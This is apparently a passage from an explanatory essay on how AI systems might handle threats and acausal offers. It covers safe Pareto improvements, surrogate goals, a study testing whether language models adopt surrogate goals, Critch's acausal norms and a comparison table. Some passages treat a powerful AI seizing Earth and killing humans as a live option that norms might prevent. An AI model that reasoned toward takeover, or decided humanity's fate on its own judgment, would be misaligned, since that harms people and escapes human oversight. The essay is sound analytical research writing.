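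Agents can also agree to renegotiate if their demands clash. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI demands a 50% share in deciding a successor's values. Its rival demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both can keep their demands but agree that, if neither gives way, they will fight for control without the device. DiGiovanni and Clifton show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) that, under mild conditions on what players believe, each prefers a program that can renegotiate. Each also gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This rules out mutual disaster, but when two agents divide a resource, the guaranteed payoff may be no more than an agent would have after giving the other everything.

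Agents might demand more if conflict does less damage, much as people can take more risks when they are insured. DiGiovanni expects others to take part only if this doesn't expose them to higher demands. How they would check this is an open question. Agents might also disagree about which improvement to adopt and have to bargain over it.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

An AI can deflect threats with a surrogate goal, a goal added to give threateners something harmless to threaten. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

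Bob's AI could care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her pressing the button. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The AI is as likely to pay as before. If it refuses, Alice loses $500, as she would by pressing the button, but Bob keeps his $10,000. If the AI pays a third of the time, Bob's average loss from a threat falls from $7,000 to about $333. Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well, so DiGiovanni suggests making the AI care slightly more about the surrogate goal (preventing the burning) than about the original goal.

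The surrogate goal has to be credible, because Alice will use the harmless threat only if she believes that the AI cares about it. DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An AI already committed to refusing all threats could gain little from a surrogate goal, because Alice would get nothing from either kind of threat. A surrogate goal also fails against someone who wants to hurt Bob for its own sake.

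Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would be equally costly to the threatener, and checked whether models gave in to both equally often. Simply explaining the goal to a model worked poorly, but fine-tuning it (training it further on examples) worked much better.

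A three-step procedure did about as well. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a money-burning threat. In a separate conversation, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. It then responded to the new version in a third conversation, without seeing the original. This procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but no one made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

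The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, so newer models may do better. But the test was fairly easy, because the threats were explicit and a model could only give in or refuse. A threat disguised as an offer would probably get past the first step, and the model would then treat it like any other offer.

### Following norms instead of making trades

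In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch suggests paying less attention to individual proposals. He argues that an agent gains more by working out what distant agents in general would value than by trading with them one at a time. These agents form what he calls an acausal society, whose members influence which norms it adopts. They can embargo certain kinds of trade to support a norm against them.

Critch thinks the most widely shared norms probably concern respect for boundaries. One of his everyday examples is getting a person's consent before entering their home. On a cosmic scale, a civilisation should get another's consent before visiting its planet or filling its region with copies of itself. He thinks agents would find such norms by reasoning about one another, without needing to run simulations. Their arguments would be related to the one that lets two FairBots cooperate.

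An AI that followed these norms might spare humanity because seizing the Earth and killing its people would violate a boundary. It wouldn't need to believe that any particular simulator exists or trust its promises. It would also be under less pressure to decide quickly, since Critch expects the norms to tolerate civilisations that take time to work out what they endorse. It would probably refuse threats, because agents that want others to respect their boundaries have reason to oppose coercion.

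A reviewer of the essay found it useful to consider the acausal economy as a whole, but doubted that human morality was a good guide to its norms. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some unknown reason. It is also unclear whom the norms protect. A powerful AI may have little to fear from others, and distant agents may not consider humans advanced enough to count. They might also regard humans as defectors because of how humans treat animals. Critch himself strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover these norms and obey them.

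An AI cannot survey distant civilisations, so it has to infer which norms they would endorse. A hostile party could try to influence this inference, perhaps by simulating many societies that share a norm that suits it. If the AI follows the norms only because it expects other agents to reward it, it is accepting one very large unverifiable proposal, and low responsiveness would make that a bad deal. An AI that values the norms for their own sake can follow them even if it refuses every proposal.

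### Six policies in three cases

In the table, the honest simulators exist and would deliver what they offer, the open threatener loses something by carrying out its threat, and the AI cannot read either party's code. Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals don't determine which offers an AI should accept, so an AI would have to combine them with another policy.

| Policy | Honest sparing offer | Open threat | Threat disguised as an offer |
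|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal | Refuses and loses the ten planets | Refuses, which deters threateners who can predict it | Refuses, so the disguise achieves nothing |
| Probabilistic acceptance | Usually accepts if the terms seem fair and payment seems likely enough | Gives in too rarely for the threat to pay, and almost never if the threat is cheap to carry out | May accept if the proposer hides what it stands to gain |
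| Limit on total losses | Accepts if the full cost fits within what remains of the limit | Refuses if the limit covers only offers; otherwise may pay up to the limit | May accept, but loses no more than the limit if it has counted every cost |
| Delayed binding | Can accept if it decides before the deadline | Has time to look for a compromise, but may invite higher demands | Escapes if it discovers the trick before the agreement binds it |
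| Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals | No direct effect | Suffers less if the threatener cooperates and carries out a harmless threat | Little protection if it doesn't recognise the threat |
| Acausal normalcy | May spare humans without counting on payment, but gets the planets only if it also meets the simulators' terms | Probably refuses, if it concludes that most agents oppose coercion | Ignores the individual deal, but a false norm could mislead it |
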